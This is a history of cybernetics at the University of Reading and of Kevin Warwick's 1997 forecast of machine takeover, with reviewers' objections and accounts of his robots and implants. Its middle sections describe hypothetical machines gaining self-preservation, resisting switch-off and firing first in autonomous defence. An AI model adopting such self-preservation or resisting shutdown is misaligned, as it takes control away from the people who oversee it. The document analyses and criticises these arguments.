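# Cybernetics at the University of Reading and Kevin Warwick's warnings of machine takeover

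## The cybernetics department at Reading from the 1960s to its closure

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener named the subject in 1948, from the Greek word for steersman. The University of Reading, in the south of England, appointed a professor of cybernetics in 1964. The next holder of the chair, the control engineer Kevin Warwick, became widely known for *March of the Machines*, a 1997 book predicting that machines more intelligent than humans would take over from them as the dominant power on Earth. Warwick argued his case in public with small robots, electronic implants in his own arm and staged Turing tests, in which a judge conversing by text tries to tell a machine from a human.

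### Feedback

The central idea of cybernetics is feedback, which means using a system's measured output to correct what it does next. A room thermostat set to 20 degrees, for example, might turn the heating on when its sensor reads 19.5 degrees and off when it reads 20.5. The heating warms the room, which changes the reading, which in turn controls the heating, so cause and effect run in a loop. A heater on a timer has no such loop and runs for its set two hours whether the day is mild or freezing. The thermostat keeps the room near 20 degrees even when someone opens a window or a crowd of guests arrives. It needs no information about windows or guests, only the gap between the actual temperature and the desired one.

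The correction must oppose the error. If it pushes the same way, the error grows, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. A late correction also causes trouble. A radiator stays hot for a while after the boiler cuts out, so the room gets warmer than the set temperature. Much of control engineering is choosing how strongly and how soon to correct so that the loop settles.

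Wiener argued that the same reasoning applies to living things. When a person reaches for a glass, the eye registers how far the hand still has to go and the brain adjusts the muscles until the gap closes. He came to this view through the electronic computing of the Second World War and contact with physiologists who studied nerves and muscles. In Britain the subject first took hold in an informal discussion group, whose history Phil Husbands and Owen Holland tell in *The Ratio Club*. The group first met in September 1949 at a London hospital for nervous diseases, and one member, W. Ross Ashby, noted in his journal that the rule was "no professors and only young people allowed in". Gordon Pask became a professor in the Department of Cybernetics at Brunel University, west of London, in 1969, according to an obituary in The Independent. Reading had appointed its own professor five years earlier.

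### Fellgett, Lovelock and the founding date

Reading's first professor of cybernetics was Peter Fellgett, a physicist who had worked at Cambridge and then at the Royal Observatory in Edinburgh. His full title was professor of cybernetics and instrument physics, and he was better known for instrument physics. Spectroscopists still speak of "Fellgett's advantage", which came out of his doctoral work on infrared light from stars. An astronomer who wants the brightness of a star at 1,000 wavelengths and has 1,000 seconds can measure them one after another, for one second each. The astronomer can also let light of all the wavelengths fall on the detector together, in a series of different mixtures, and separate them afterwards by calculation. Each wavelength then contributes to the measurement for most of the session. Random noise from the detector partly cancels over time, so for N wavelengths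 the ratio of signal to noise improves by a factor of about √N, or roughly 32 in this case. The gain depends on the noise coming from the detector, as it did with the infrared detectors of the time, and largely disappears when the noise comes from the light itself.

At Reading, Fellgett also worked with the mathematician Michael Gerzon on Ambisonics, a method of surround sound. Ordinary stereo stores one signal per loudspeaker, whereas Ambisonics stores four signals that describe the sound arriving at one point. One gives its overall strength, and the other three give its front-back, left-right and up-down components. A sound S coming from an angle θ to the left of straight ahead, at ear level, contributes S cos θ to the front-back signal and S sin θ to the left-right one. A decoder works out what each loudspeaker must play, wherever the listener has put it. Ambisonics involves little feedback,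 but it fits the "communication" half of Wiener's definition and suggests how broadly Fellgett took the subject.

James Lovelock was the best-known scientist linked to the department in these years. He invented the electron capture detector, which finds minute traces of chemicals in air, and had worked for himself since 1964. The Science Museum Group's *Lovelock, James Ephraim 1919* describes his university posts from then on as honorary. He was a visiting professor at Reading from 1967 to 1990. The University of Reading's *EC3 James Lovelock and Cybernetics at Reading* (2023), the notice of a talk by Richard Mitchell, gives Gaia theory as the reason, because if the Earth regulates itself, it is a cybernetic system.

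In *Atmospheric homeostasis by and for the biosphere*, Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis (1974) pointed out that liquid water had always been present and acidity had stayed near neutral during the 3.2 billion years for which they reckoned life had existed, although the radiation reaching the Earth had changed a great deal. A room that stays at 20 degrees while the weather swings probably has a thermostat, and they proposed that life itself kept the planet's conditions steady in a similar way. Lovelock and Watson (1982) modelled the long-term regulation of the Earth's temperature through biological control of carbon dioxide. This would stabilise the temperature if warmth made living things remove more carbon dioxide from the air, since less carbon dioxide traps less heat and the planet would cool again.

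Unlike a thermostat, the Earth has no target set by anyone, so Gaia theory has to explain how a steady state comes about without one. A long record of stable conditions does not explain this on its own, because a planet might also stay habitable through chemistry or luck. The question is a cybernetic one whatever the answer, which is enough to explain Lovelock's place at Reading.

The department's founding date is less certain than the date of Fellgett's arrival. The University of Reading's *centenary timeline* has entries for the founding of Meteorology in 1965 and the opening of Typography in 1975, but none for cybernetics. The notice of Mitchell's talk places Lovelock in a "Department of Cybernetics" from 1967, but this may be the later name applied retrospectively. An encyclopedia entry, *Lovelock, James 1919–*, has "engineering and cybernetics" instead. For *Homeostatic Tendencies of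 the Earth's Atmosphere*, another paper with Margulis from 1974, Lovelock gave his address as Reading's "Dept. of Applied Physical Science", and for the 1982 paper with Watson he gave the Department of Cybernetics. The name may have changed in between, or cybernetics may have been part of a larger unit at first. A visiting professor's address is weak evidence, however, and on the other 1974 paper Lovelock gave his home in Wiltshire. Reading certainly had a professor of cybernetics from 1964 and a department of that name by 1982. The date of its first cybernetics degree remains unclear.

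### Warwick takes the chair

Fellgett retired in 1987 and Warwick succeeded him as professor. Warwick had left school at 16 for an apprenticeship in telephone engineering, then taken a first degree at Aston University in 1976 and a doctorate at Imperial College London under John Westcott, a specialist in control systems. He then held posts at the universities of Oxford, Newcastle and Warwick. His early research was on self-tuning controllers, which show what "learning" means to a control engineer.

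Take the heated room again, and let T be its temperature in degrees above the air outside. Over each ten minutes the room keeps a fraction a of that warmth and gains b degrees for every unit of heat u:

T(next) = a·T + b·u

If a is 0.9 and b is 1, a controller can hold the room at 10 degrees above the outside air by choosing u = 10 − 0.9·T, which comes to one unit of heat every ten minutes. If someone then opens a window and a drops to 0.8, a controller that still uses 0.9 will let the room settle at about 9.1 degrees. A self-tuning controller compares the temperature it predicted with the one it measured, calculates from the difference that a is now 0.8, and adjusts the heat to bring the room back to 10. Because real measurements are noisy, the controller estimates a and b from a run of readings and keeps updating them.

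Warwick's 1982 thesis applied this method to systems in "state-space" form and produced the first self-tuning controller of that kind. The state is a list of the quantities that together determine what a system will do next, such as the temperatures of the air, the walls and the radiator. Engineers write the list as a vector x, with one equation for how it changes, x(next) = Ax + Bu, and another for what the sensors pick up, y = Cx. The controller has more to estimate than in the simple room, but the principle is the same. It still learns only the numbers in the equations from the data, after the engineer has chosen the form of the equations and the target.

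Warwick's work was well regarded, and by the age of 40 he held higher doctorates from Imperial College and the Czech Academy of Sciences. His early article *Cybernetics* (Warwick, 1994), dedicated to Wiener's memory, presented the subject as a framework for running real-world systems. It took examples from industrial processes and did not dwell on danger. Warwick published *March of the Machines* three years later.

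In between, and for a decade afterwards, the department's public image changed. Warwick's group built the Seven Dwarfs, small wheeled robots that learned to avoid obstacles, and in 2001 a magazine sold a version of them in parts for readers to assemble. Students built a walking robot cat, Hissing Sid, named after the hiss of the compressed air that drove its legs. Warwick took it on a lecture tour of Russia, and it made the news when British Airways refused it a ticket because the airline did not allow animals in the cabin. In 2000 Warwick gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a long-running British science series for young people, under the title *The Rise of Robots*. He also won a research council award for a robot league for schools.

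Some critics thought showmanship had replaced engineering in particular projects of Warwick's, but his standing in the profession is evidence against extending that charge to his work as a whole. The University of Reading's *Panel to assess quality of university research* (2005) announced his place on the body that would judge research in Britain's electrical and electronic engineering departments. In the same year, members of Parliament proposed a motion congratulating him on attracting students to science. The publicity also shaped how the university remembers cybernetics. Its centenary timeline leaves out the department but has an entry for 1998, the year of Warwick's first implant, on "the world's first human cyborg".

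### What the students learned

The teaching was more conventional than the headlines. The University of Reading's *MSc Cybernetics* (2006) describes the master's course for 2007 entry, which took its aims from Wiener's phrase about animal and machine. Applicants needed a degree in engineering, cybernetics or a closely related subject, and mathematics that included differential equations and Laplace transforms, a standard tool for analysing feedback loops. Students chose 120 credits from a list of 20 modules and then wrote a dissertation worth 60. The largest modules, at 20 credits each, were Advanced Control and Computer Controlled Feedback Systems. The biological modules included Biomechanics, Bionics and Biomedical Instrumentation, and students could also take Neural Networks, Manipulator Robotics, Virtual Reality and Mind as Motion. None of the listed modules was about the long-term future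 of intelligent machines, though a lecturer could have raised the subject in any of them.

Undergraduates on the four-year engineering degree built robots as a group project. In the University of Reading's *Cybernetics Robot Rally* (2005), four teams of third-year students raced their robots around a course on campus.

The University of Reading's *BSc Cybernetics* (2016) describes the three-year degree taken by one of its last intakes, which arrived in 2014. The course mostly resembled a degree in electronics and computing with control theory added. First-year students took programming, software engineering, mathematics and Cybernetics and Circuits, the only module with the subject's name in its title. The second year covered signal processing, control systems, sensors, neural networks and robots. The final year had a 40-credit project and compulsory modules on state space and on system identification,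 which means estimating a system's equations from its behaviour and was close to Warwick's own starting point. Ten of that year's 120 credits went to the social, legal and ethical aspects of science and engineering, so graduates would have had little formal preparation for judging whether the self-correcting machines they were trained to build might one day take over.

### Absorption and closure

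Cybernetics at Reading lost its independence in stages. A specification from about 2003 for a joint degree with computer science already places the teaching department inside a School of Systems Engineering, but the date of the merger is uncertain. The old name survived within the school for some years. The university was still advertising its "world-renowned Cybernetics Department" in 2005, and the 2007 master's course had its own board of studies for cybernetics. By 2014 the board for the bachelor's degree covered systems engineering as a whole. The University of Reading's *Environment template (REF5)*, part of its submission to the 2014 national research assessment, lists "Cybernetic Intelligence" as one of three research groups in the school. Brunel's cybernetics department had lost its independence much earlier, becoming a division of electrical engineering during the cuts of the early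 1980s, when the prevailing view was that small departments were uneconomic.

Warwick left in 2014 for Coventry University, where he became deputy vice-chancellor for research. The results of the national assessment came out that December, and in February 2015 Reading's management began a 15-week examination of the school's "long-term viability" (University of Reading, *Update on the review of the School of Systems Engineering*, 2015). On 13 July the university's council voted to close the school.

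The University of Reading's *Major reorganisation of Systems Engineering activity approved* (2015) gave three reasons for the decision: research quality and grant income had not improved enough, the school kept running at a loss (£1.94 million in 2013–14), and its courses other than computer science had too few students to be viable. The bachelor's degree in computer science accounted for nearly 60% of the school's undergraduates, while many of the strongest researchers worked in subjects with small enrolments, such as electronic engineering. Warwick's departure was not among the published reasons, and it could not have caused the 2013–14 deficit, which came the year before he left. The decision was not a judgement on his predictions, but it suggests that two decades of television appearances and school robot leagues had not filled the courses, at least by the end.

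The council stopped admissions to several bachelor's degrees from 2016, including cybernetics, robotics, artificial intelligence and electronic engineering. A master's in robotics had already replaced the one in cybernetics. Computer science became its own department, neuroscience moved to psychology, and part of the control and robotics group moved to construction management to work on sustainable energy. The rest of cybernetics joined a new Department of Bio-Engineering in the School of Biological Sciences, which also took on the students who had not yet finished. For students who started the cybernetics degree in 2014, most final-year module codes began with BI, while earlier codes had begun with SE.

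## The argument of "March of the Machines" and its critics

The London publisher Century published *March of the Machines*, subtitled *Why the New Race of Robots Will Rule the World*, on 6 March 1997. A slightly revised paperback followed in 1998 as *In the Mind of the Machine*, and the University of Illinois Press published an American edition under the original title in 2004. The book is chatty and free of mathematics, and much of it describes the robots at Reading. The day after the book first came out, Warwick gave a shorter version of the argument in Times Higher Education, a weekly paper for British universities, under the headline *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997).

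### From intelligence to slavery

Warwick attributed human dominance of the Earth to intelligence alone, since many animals are stronger or faster than people. He reasoned that anything more intelligent could take over the top position. He did not expect the rival to be biological. If someone were born with 1,000 times normal brain power, he wrote, the rest of us could probably drop this person in the Thames one night and sleep soundly. This joke undermines his premise, because if ordinary people could dispose of such an intellect, intelligence is not enough for dominance. A rival would also need numbers, allies or control of something dangerous, and much of the remaining argument is about how machines might get these.

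Warwick accepted that machines might never be conscious or think as humans do, but denied that this would keep them below human intelligence. He argued that a brain has little room to grow, whereas a network of machines can keep expanding and make decisions over a wide area. He had already defended the possibility of machines more intelligent than humans in September 1995, at a meeting of the British Association, a body that promotes science. Steve Connor (1995), in *Machines 'could take over planet'*, quoted him as saying that no mathematical or scientific theory ruled out a life form more intelligent than humans. That is a fair point, but it leaves open how hard one would be to build and how long it would take. In 1995 Warwick mostly said "It's possible". Eighteen months later he was certain that machines would grow more and more intelligent, and expected them to reach the human level "in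 the not too distant future".

Competition would lead people to hand decisions over to machines. A firm that automates saves money or acts faster than its rivals, so the rivals have to follow. Warwick thought a network without physical power could take over only banking, the stock exchange and trade, though that would still be a lot of control. His main worry was military automation, which would turn war into "a chess game for machines, with humans as the pawns". He imagined a defence system that answers an attack with missiles or pilotless fighters, without any human action. If its designers also let it be intelligent, it might work out that firing first is safer than waiting, especially if the enemy has a similar system. The side with the more intelligent system would win, so neither side could safely hold back.

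This example is the strongest part of the argument because the machines in it need no ambitions of their own. They only have to pursue the victory they were built for and be allowed to choose when to act. Takeover requires a further goal, which Warwick identified in the book as self-preservation. Designers would deliberately give this goal to some machines, above all autonomous weapons, since a cruise missile that does not protect itself never reaches its target. Other machines would acquire it by rewriting their own programs. Those that happened to resist being switched off would tend to last longer, and so would make up a growing share of the survivors. But this process works only if people do not remove the resistant machines first, and engineers in a laboratory would presumably scrap a robot that resisted being switched off. Unlike the military route, the evolutionary one therefore assumes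 that people have already lost some control.

Warwick expected readers to object that someone could always turn the machines off. He replied that a country doing so in wartime would leave itself defenceless, and that nobody could switch off the internet because it was too big and people relied on it too much. In both cases, the obstacle is the harm that switching off would cause. People depend on the electricity grid in the same way, but that dependence has not led to a machine takeover. Dependence becomes dangerous in Warwick's sense only when the system has aims that conflict with those of the people who rely on it.

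He went on to predict "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets. The book's second chapter is set in 2050. In a passage that Hal Finney (1999) reproduced on an internet mailing list, machines keep many humans as general labourers, who follow orders in a very limited vocabulary and work on rough terrain or in awkwardly shaped spaces. A later chapter adds gladiatorial combat and the hunting of humans for sport. Warwick expected cruelty because of an analogy he had used in 1995. He argued that humans are not "nice and generous" to less intelligent animals, so they cannot count on machines being any kinder.

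The analogy gives more reason to expect that machines would be indifferent to humans than that they would enslave them. Humans keep animals because they want meat, wool, labour or company. Machines clever enough to run the world could probably build a robot that climbs into awkward spaces, and would then have little use for human labourers. The book's prediction that "we will rapidly become merely an insignificant historical dot" fits the argument better than the farms do.

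One remedy Warwick proposed was for humans to become part machine, which he later pursued with implants. The publisher's description of his *March of the Machines* (1997) mentions another, describing an "urgent need for an anti-proliferation treaty". The arms race in his argument would make a treaty necessary but also hard to get, since each side gains by cheating. In April 1998 he put the problem to a brainstorming evening at the Institute for Social Inventions in London. According to an account that Spudboy100 (2002) reposted, the suggestions included a peace treaty with the robots that gave them the moon.

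### The dated forecasts

The best-known dates come from the back cover of the 1997 edition, which Vice's *We Must End Our Obsession with Robots That Look Like Humans* (2014) reproduced. Publishers usually write back covers, so the words are probably not Warwick's own. The publisher's separate description of the hardback was even bolder. Warwick's article had no dates. The table sets the publisher's wording beside what reporters took down from Warwick's talks.

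| Origin | Forecast | Falls due |
|---|---|---|
| Warwick's talk, 1995 | A computer that matches "some of the thinking abilities of humans" within 50 years | 2045 |
| Warwick's talk, 1995 | Machines could begin to take over "by the end of the next century" | 2100 |
| Back cover, 1997 | "robots already exist with the brain power of insects" | 1997 |
| Back cover, 1997 | "Within five years, robots will exist with the brain power of cats" | 2002 |
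| Back cover, 1997 | "In 10 to 50 years, robots will exist that are more intelligent than humans" | 2007 to 2047 |
| Publisher's description, 1997 | "in 10 years, they could be as intelligent as humans" | 2007 |
| Warwick's talk, 1998 | Computing power far greater than the human brain's within 20 years | 2018 |

The insect claim was based on the Seven Dwarfs, robots that avoided obstacles and learned. A wasp does both, but it also flies, hunts, builds a nest and finds its way home, so the claim holds only for a small part of what an insect does. The cat forecast failed, because no robot in 2002 came near a cat's abilities. Reading's own Hissing Sid resembled a cat only in shape. Even in late 2026, when robots walk over rough ground and software identifies objects extremely well, it is hard to name one machine with a cat's agility and self-reliance. The ten-year forecast of human-level robots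 also failed. The publisher may have had doubts early on, because the 1998 blurb for Warwick's *In the Mind of the Machine* kept the wasp comparison and the treaty but dropped the cat forecast and the ten-year timescale.

The range of 10 to 50 years has held up much better, and two decades of it remain. Warwick used "robot" and "machine" interchangeably and counted computer networks as both, so his forecast covers software. As of late 2026, AI systems outdo nearly everyone at some kinds of intellectual work, including parts of mathematics and programming, although robots' physical skills lag well behind. The more modest forecast of 1995 came true earlier than predicted.

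In the Vice article, Martin Robbins cited the back cover as an example of "extravagant claims". He argued that expecting faster computers to become intelligent was like expecting a car with enough horsepower to turn into a starship, and pointed out that his laptop could not write his article without him. Language models can now write such articles, but Robbins was right that speed alone does not produce intelligence. By many estimates, the largest supercomputers of 2018 exceeded the brain's computing power, as Warwick had forecast, but they were not more intelligent than people. Researchers also had to find ways to train programs to use that power.

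In 1995 Warwick said that a machine takeover might begin by 2100, but in the book's scenario it is complete by 2050. In an interview with Sharon Marshall, *in half century computers rule world*, he again gave 2050 as the year by which humans could be at the mercy of computers. Neither date has arrived, and more capable machines alone would not show that he was right, because his argument also requires that machines have hostile aims and that people be unable to stop them. Reviewers mostly criticized those two steps.

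### What the reviewers objected to

Don Braben, in New Scientist in May 1997, complained that Warwick never said clearly what intelligence is, although his whole thesis depends on it. Alex Andrew showed why this matters in *In the Mind of the Machine* (1999), a review of the 1998 edition for the cybernetics journal Kybernetes. For most of the book, Andrew wrote, Warwick equates intelligence with the power to dominate. The most intelligent beings then dominate by definition, and a computer that wins at chess has not shown that kind of intelligence. If intelligence means skill at solving problems, the chess computer does count, but Warwick then needs an argument that problem-solvers end up in charge. Andrew noticed him switching between meanings, for instance when he was encouraged by visitors who found the Reading robots lifelike. The objection succeeds, and Warwick's own example of the superhuman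 in the Thames is a counterexample.

Andrew was otherwise a friendly critic who thought the warning deserved "careful attention". A second review by Andrew, in the journal Robotica, gave a private address in Earley, next to the Reading campus, but it is uncertain whether Andrew had worked at the university. In the Kybernetes review, Andrew praised the group for building real robots, since people who simulate robots on a computer easily make the simulated world too tidy. The review also noted that Warwick promised to deal with consciousness in chapter six but then said little about it. Warwick held that machines' emotions might be quite unlike human ones, yet listed music as a field in which machines could be creative. Andrew pointed out that humans keep an advantage if they are the judges of the music.

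Other reviewers doubted that machines would want to rule. John Durant, in the New Statesman in April 1997, objected to a passage about IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. It had won the first game of its 1996 match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. Warwick wrote that it had "let Kasparov win" after showing him who was better. Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible positions and scoring them, and had no way of deciding to let an opponent win. Within weeks of Durant's review, an improved Deep Blue won a rematch, which supported Warwick's view of what machines could do but not of what they would want. Durant called computers "expressions of our power" and wondered why Warwick continued his research if he believed his own thesis. Warwick had told the 1995 meeting that the short-term benefits were enormous. He could also have replied that one professor's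 withdrawal from a race changes little, though everyone else in the race could use the same excuse.

Thomas Donaldson went further in the magazine Cryonics, calling the main argument "almost laughable". In John Grigg's (1999) summary of the review, Donaldson observed that the cleverest people seldom rule human societies, and that educated Greek slaves served Roman masters without rebelling. He argued that a desire to rule does not come automatically with intelligence, and that programmers could make computers obedient and have them consult people about anything unusual. This is a good answer to anyone who infers ambition from intelligence. But Warwick had a separate account of where a dangerous goal might come from, and the rule about consulting people is weakest in his military example, because a missile defence that waits for permission may lose to one that does not.

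Andrew also thought Warwick underestimated how far machines lagged behind living things in flexibility. Machines could learn, and researchers had made impressive claims for simulated evolution, but the simulated environments bore little relation to the real world. He was plainly right in 1999. The objection has since lost much of its force for intellectual work, but less for physical work. Warwick partly concedes the point in his picture of 2050, in which machines still need human bodies for rough ground.

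The strongest objection is that people would have machines on their side too. Warwick compared an isolated brain, which cannot grow, with machines that can. Andrew argued that the proper comparison is between a breakaway faction of machines and humans working with "loyal or enslaved machines", and that takeover then looks rather less likely. V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva made a similar point in *Human Physiology* in 2000, arguing that people could use other machines against the rebels. Warwick's argument about the limits of the brain does not answer this objection. His best reply would be that the loyal machines might not stay loyal. If most of them share a design, a fault that turns one against its owners could turn the others too. Andrew's comparison is reassuring only while people have trustworthy machines that are about as capable as the rebels. The book gives no reason to rule that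 out.

Andrew still did not think people were safe. In the review, Andrew described Warwick as "jumping the gun" on a deliberate, orchestrated takeover and listed likelier disasters. People might use intelligent machines against one another, or accept harmful side effects for short-term benefits, as they had with the motor car. They might also come to depend on machines that seem reliable and then meet an unforeseen fault. Andrew's example was the millennium bug, the expected failure of computers that stored years as two digits. That disaster did not come, after a great deal of repair work, but the general point stands. It includes the best parts of Warwick's case, the arms race and the unusable off switch, without assuming that machines want anything.

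Near the end, Andrew brought in Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis. If humans damage the processes that keep the Earth habitable, its surface could come to suit machines better than people, which would make takeover more likely. Andrew admitted that this was even more speculative than the book.

### The Christmas Lectures dispute

By 2000 the warning had made Warwick famous enough for the Royal Institution to choose him for its Christmas Lectures, which appalled some AI researchers. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Simon Colton (2000) protested on behalf of the committee that ran Britain's largest AI society, the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and the Simulation of Behaviour. Colton called Warwick a "computologer", someone who uses computer science to make prophecies as an astrologer uses astronomy. He also applied the label to Roger Penrose, the mathematician who argued that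 computers would never be intelligent. The committee complained that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's opinions, and that the lectures would present him to children as an expert who spoke for the field.

Colton cited no survey of researchers and did not say which step of the takeover argument is wrong. He wrote that the society's members avoided predictions about the long-term future of AI and worked on proving theorems, harmonising melodies and beating chess grandmasters. That is a respectable policy for a scientist, but it left public discussion of the long term to people like Warwick and Penrose. The complaint about representation was stronger, since a lecturer with minority views should tell the audience that few researchers share them.

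The committee considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the description of Warwick as an AI expert, but decided against it. It also considered holding a "robots won't rule" conference. Times Higher Education reported that the Royal Institution had received 28 complaints, some of which its director of operations, Alan Winter, found remarkably similar. Winter did not defend the prediction, but he defended Warwick as a respected academic and a good communicator, and said that a certain sector of robotics "has it in for Kevin". Warwick did not defend the prediction either, and replied that the lectures were "all about exciting kids and people about science".

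Colton's article appeared after the first lecture but before Channel 4 had broadcast any of them. Ralph Rayner, who had watched all the lectures with his youngest son, wrote to the paper in January 2001 that they were "balanced and thought-provoking" and not sensationalist. One parent's letter is slight evidence, but Rayner had at least seen the lectures. Warwick had also softened his tone for a young audience. In *The race to control the robot*, an article for teachers before the lectures, he wrote that children who grew up with computers and robots would "control what happens to us all", whereas in his book the machines had that control.

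### Warwick's later statements

Warwick maintained his warning, but his attitude to the outcome changed. In a Times Higher Education profile published in the week of the first lecture, he suggested that it is arrogant to believe humans will always be more intelligent than machines, and the book's American edition brought its argument to new readers in 2004. In a paper on upgrading humans with implants, which Peter Otto (2008) discussed in *Dreaming of Cyborgs, Sex, and Catastrophe*, Warwick supposed that many people would become part machine and leave the others behind "as some kind of subspecies". He then asked, "what is the problem?", and whether an enhanced person would mind witnessing "the funeral of humankind". In 1997 he had wanted a treaty to prevent something like this. By 2008 he counted upgraded humans among the superior beings, with people who stayed as they were in the position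 of the farm animals.

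## The robots and the implants

Warwick used the Seven Dwarfs, his group's small wheeled robots, to show that machines could learn from experience. He began having electronics implanted in his arm the year after *March of the Machines* came out.

### How the Seven Dwarfs learned

Each robot had a castor at the front for balance and two separately driven rear wheels, and it steered by turning one wheel faster than the other. Ultrasonic sensors measured the distance to obstacles by timing echoes. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so an echo that returns after six thousandths of a second comes from something about a metre away. Warwick, Kelly and colleagues (1995), in *Behaviour and learning in completely autonomous mobile robots*, pointed out that no cable linked the robots to a computer or power supply and that nobody steered them by radio.

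The robots learned by trial and error. Kelly, Keating and Warwick based the method on sets of "fuzzy automata" (*Mutual learning by autonomous mobile robots*, 1997). Each automaton is a list of possible actions for one kind of situation, with a probability attached to each action. "Fuzzy" means that the situations overlap, so an obstacle at a middling distance can count partly as near and partly as far. The robot picks an action at random according to the probabilities, and the program then raises or lowers them depending on the result.

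Suppose something is close on the robot's left, and the robot is equally likely to turn left, turn right or go forward. It turns right, and the obstacle gets further away. A simple rule might take a fifth of the probability from each of the other two actions and add it to turning right. The next time, the robot goes forward and gets too close. The rule might then take a fifth of the probability from going forward and divide it between the two turns. These numbers are illustrative, and Reading's formula may have differed.

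| Something close on the left | Turn right | Turn left | Go forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After a reward for turning right | 47% | 27% | 27% |
| After a punishment for going forward | 49% | 29% | 21% |

After a few dozen steps like these, the robot would turn right nearly every time. In *The Development of Shared Experience Learning in a Group of Mobile Robots*, a 1997 Reading doctoral thesis, Kelly found that reward and punishment together clearly worked better than either alone. Reward alone did much better than punishment alone, probably because a punishment rules out one action without showing which of the others is right.

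This is real learning, but the engineers had already chosen the situations, the actions and what counted as a good result, much as the designer of a self-tuning controller chooses the equations. Critics called the choice of automata arbitrary. Ashdown and Mitchell (2005), in *Dynamic automata for mobile robot learning*, accepted the criticism and let the set of automata change during learning. They also called moving around without hitting things a "simple task".

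Later robots signalled to one another after each action. A robot transmitted its situation, what it did and the reward it got, and the other robots updated their probabilities as if they had done the same. In the example above, a robot that had never met an obstacle on its left would still raise its probability of turning right from 33% to 47%. Kelly, Keating and Warwick tested this with two robots, and the one that received the other's experiences learned faster and more reliably. Kelly also tried to make a group of robots flock. Without a leader or a destination, they clumped together, because nothing in their programs made them go anywhere.

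*Museum Robots*, by Hutt and Warwick, described versions of the robots for public exhibition, including one at the Science Museum in London. In one exhibit, six robots started with random actions and learned in about two minutes to follow each other in a line. Two other exhibits involved no learning. In one of these, a visitor used a joystick to steer a robot around an arena while another robot chased it by following a fixed rule to turn towards the visitor's robot and drive at full speed. A robot can evidently look like a hunter without having learned anything, so visitors' impressions that the Reading robots were lifelike were poor evidence of intelligence.

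### Buffalo and the robot "suicide"

In the best-known experiment, a robot at Reading learned to move around without bumping into things, and the team then used the internet to pass this learning to a robot at the State University of New York at Buffalo. The Reading robot used an artificial neural network, a program made of simple units whose connections strengthen or weaken with experience. The 1999 edition of the *Guinness Book of Records* listed this as the first robot learning experiment over the internet.

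The distance of about 5,000 kilometres between the robots had no bearing on their intelligence. If two robots have similar sensors and wheels, one can pass on its skill as a list of numbers, which could just as well be posted on a disk. But the ease of copying matters, because a person who has learned to drive cannot copy the skill to someone else, whereas what one machine learns can be sent to thousands of others the same day. The experiment therefore supports Warwick's view that networks of machines have an advantage over separate brains, but it doesn't show that the copied skill was impressive.

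Another Reading robot supposedly "committed suicide" because it could not cope with its environment. Suicide requires some idea of being alive and a wish to die, and nothing in the design of these robots provided either. A learning fault is much more likely. If every action in a cramped corner is punished, for example, useful actions are no longer more probable than others, and the robot may stall or keep hitting the wall. The story does show that people who build learning machines cannot always foresee what the machines will do, but it is hard to square with Warwick's prediction that machines would come to protect themselves.

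### The robot with rat neurons

In 2008 the group used living rat neurons to steer a robot. They grew the neurons in a dish on a flat array of electrodes that could stimulate the cells and record their activity. When the robot's ultrasonic sensors detected an obstacle, a computer converted the reading into electrical pulses for the culture. The computer then translated the pattern of the neurons' response into commands for the wheels. The robot's movement changed the next sensor reading, which closed the feedback loop.

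Warwick wrote in *Upgrading Humans via Implants* that year that the first goal was to train the culture to drive the robot forwards without hitting anything. The neurons did control the robot, but the Seven Dwarfs had done the same task more than ten years earlier with cheap electronics. It is also hard to tell how much of the steering the culture had learned, because neurons fire with or without a stimulus, and people had designed the software that translated signals between the culture and the robot.

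The better reason for the project was biological. Warwick, Xydas and colleagues explained in *Controlling a Mobile Robot with a Biological Brain* that recording from individual neurons in a whole animal damages tissue, while a culture can grow on electrodes that leave the cells intact. The University of Reading (2008) presented the robot in its press release as a chance to study complex behaviour that stayed closely tied to the activity of individual neurons. Warwick was more interested in how people should treat such a robot, and asked whether one with as many neurons as a dog would need a licence. The robot is weak evidence about machine intelligence because the part that was supposed to be intelligent was a culture of living neurons.

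### Joining the machines

Warwick justified the implants with his prediction that machines would overtake the human brain. He argued that people had to enhance themselves with technology or be left behind. "There is no way I want to stay a mere human," he said. He called the experiments Project Cyborg, after the word for a creature that is part human and part machine, and described them in his book *I, Cyborg*.

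For the remedy to work, an implant would have to make people more intelligent or give them control over more intelligent machines. It would also have to leave the human part in charge, and Warwick described a case where it might not. He was helping to design a brain stimulator for Parkinson's disease that would predict a tremor several seconds ahead and prevent it. The computer's job, he wrote, was "to out-think the human brain" and stop it doing what it would otherwise do. That is welcome when it prevents a tremor, but if an implanted computer can overrule the brain, joining with machines could allow them to take over.

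Neither of the Reading implants came near this problem, because neither was in the brain.

### The chip of 1998

On 24 August 1998 a doctor, George Boulos, made a hole in Warwick's upper left arm, inserted a glass capsule 22 mm long and 4 mm across, and closed the cut with a couple of stitches. The capsule held an RFID transmitter, a small chip that sends an identifying number by radio to a nearby reader. It had no battery and drew its power from a coil in the reader. Computers at Reading recognised the number, opened doors, switched on lights and greeted him with "Hello Professor Warwick" at the entrance. The team chose the upper arm partly so that he could move it if the signal was weak.

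The chip had no connection to Warwick's nerves and sent the same number whatever he was doing. A card in his pocket would have opened the doors just as well, and vets were already putting similar chips into pets. Warwick said he mainly wanted to find out what the body would accept and how easily a reader could pick up the signal. He also argued that nobody can forget or lose an implant. Nightclubs in Barcelona and Rotterdam later used such chips to admit customers.

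In August 2002, soon after the murder of two girls in the English town of Soham, Warwick reportedly offered to implant a tracking device in an 11-year-old girl. Many worried parents welcomed the plan, but children's societies raised ethical concerns and it did not go ahead. The 1998 chip could not have found a missing child, because it worked only next to a reader. A tracker would have needed its own power and a link to a telephone or satellite network. In *Upgrading Humans via Implants*, Warwick still defended the general idea by comparing it with vaccination, which he said people accept without fully understanding. The comparison is weak because tracking implants had no record of preventing abductions, whereas vaccines had long been shown to prevent disease.

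### The nerve implant of 2002

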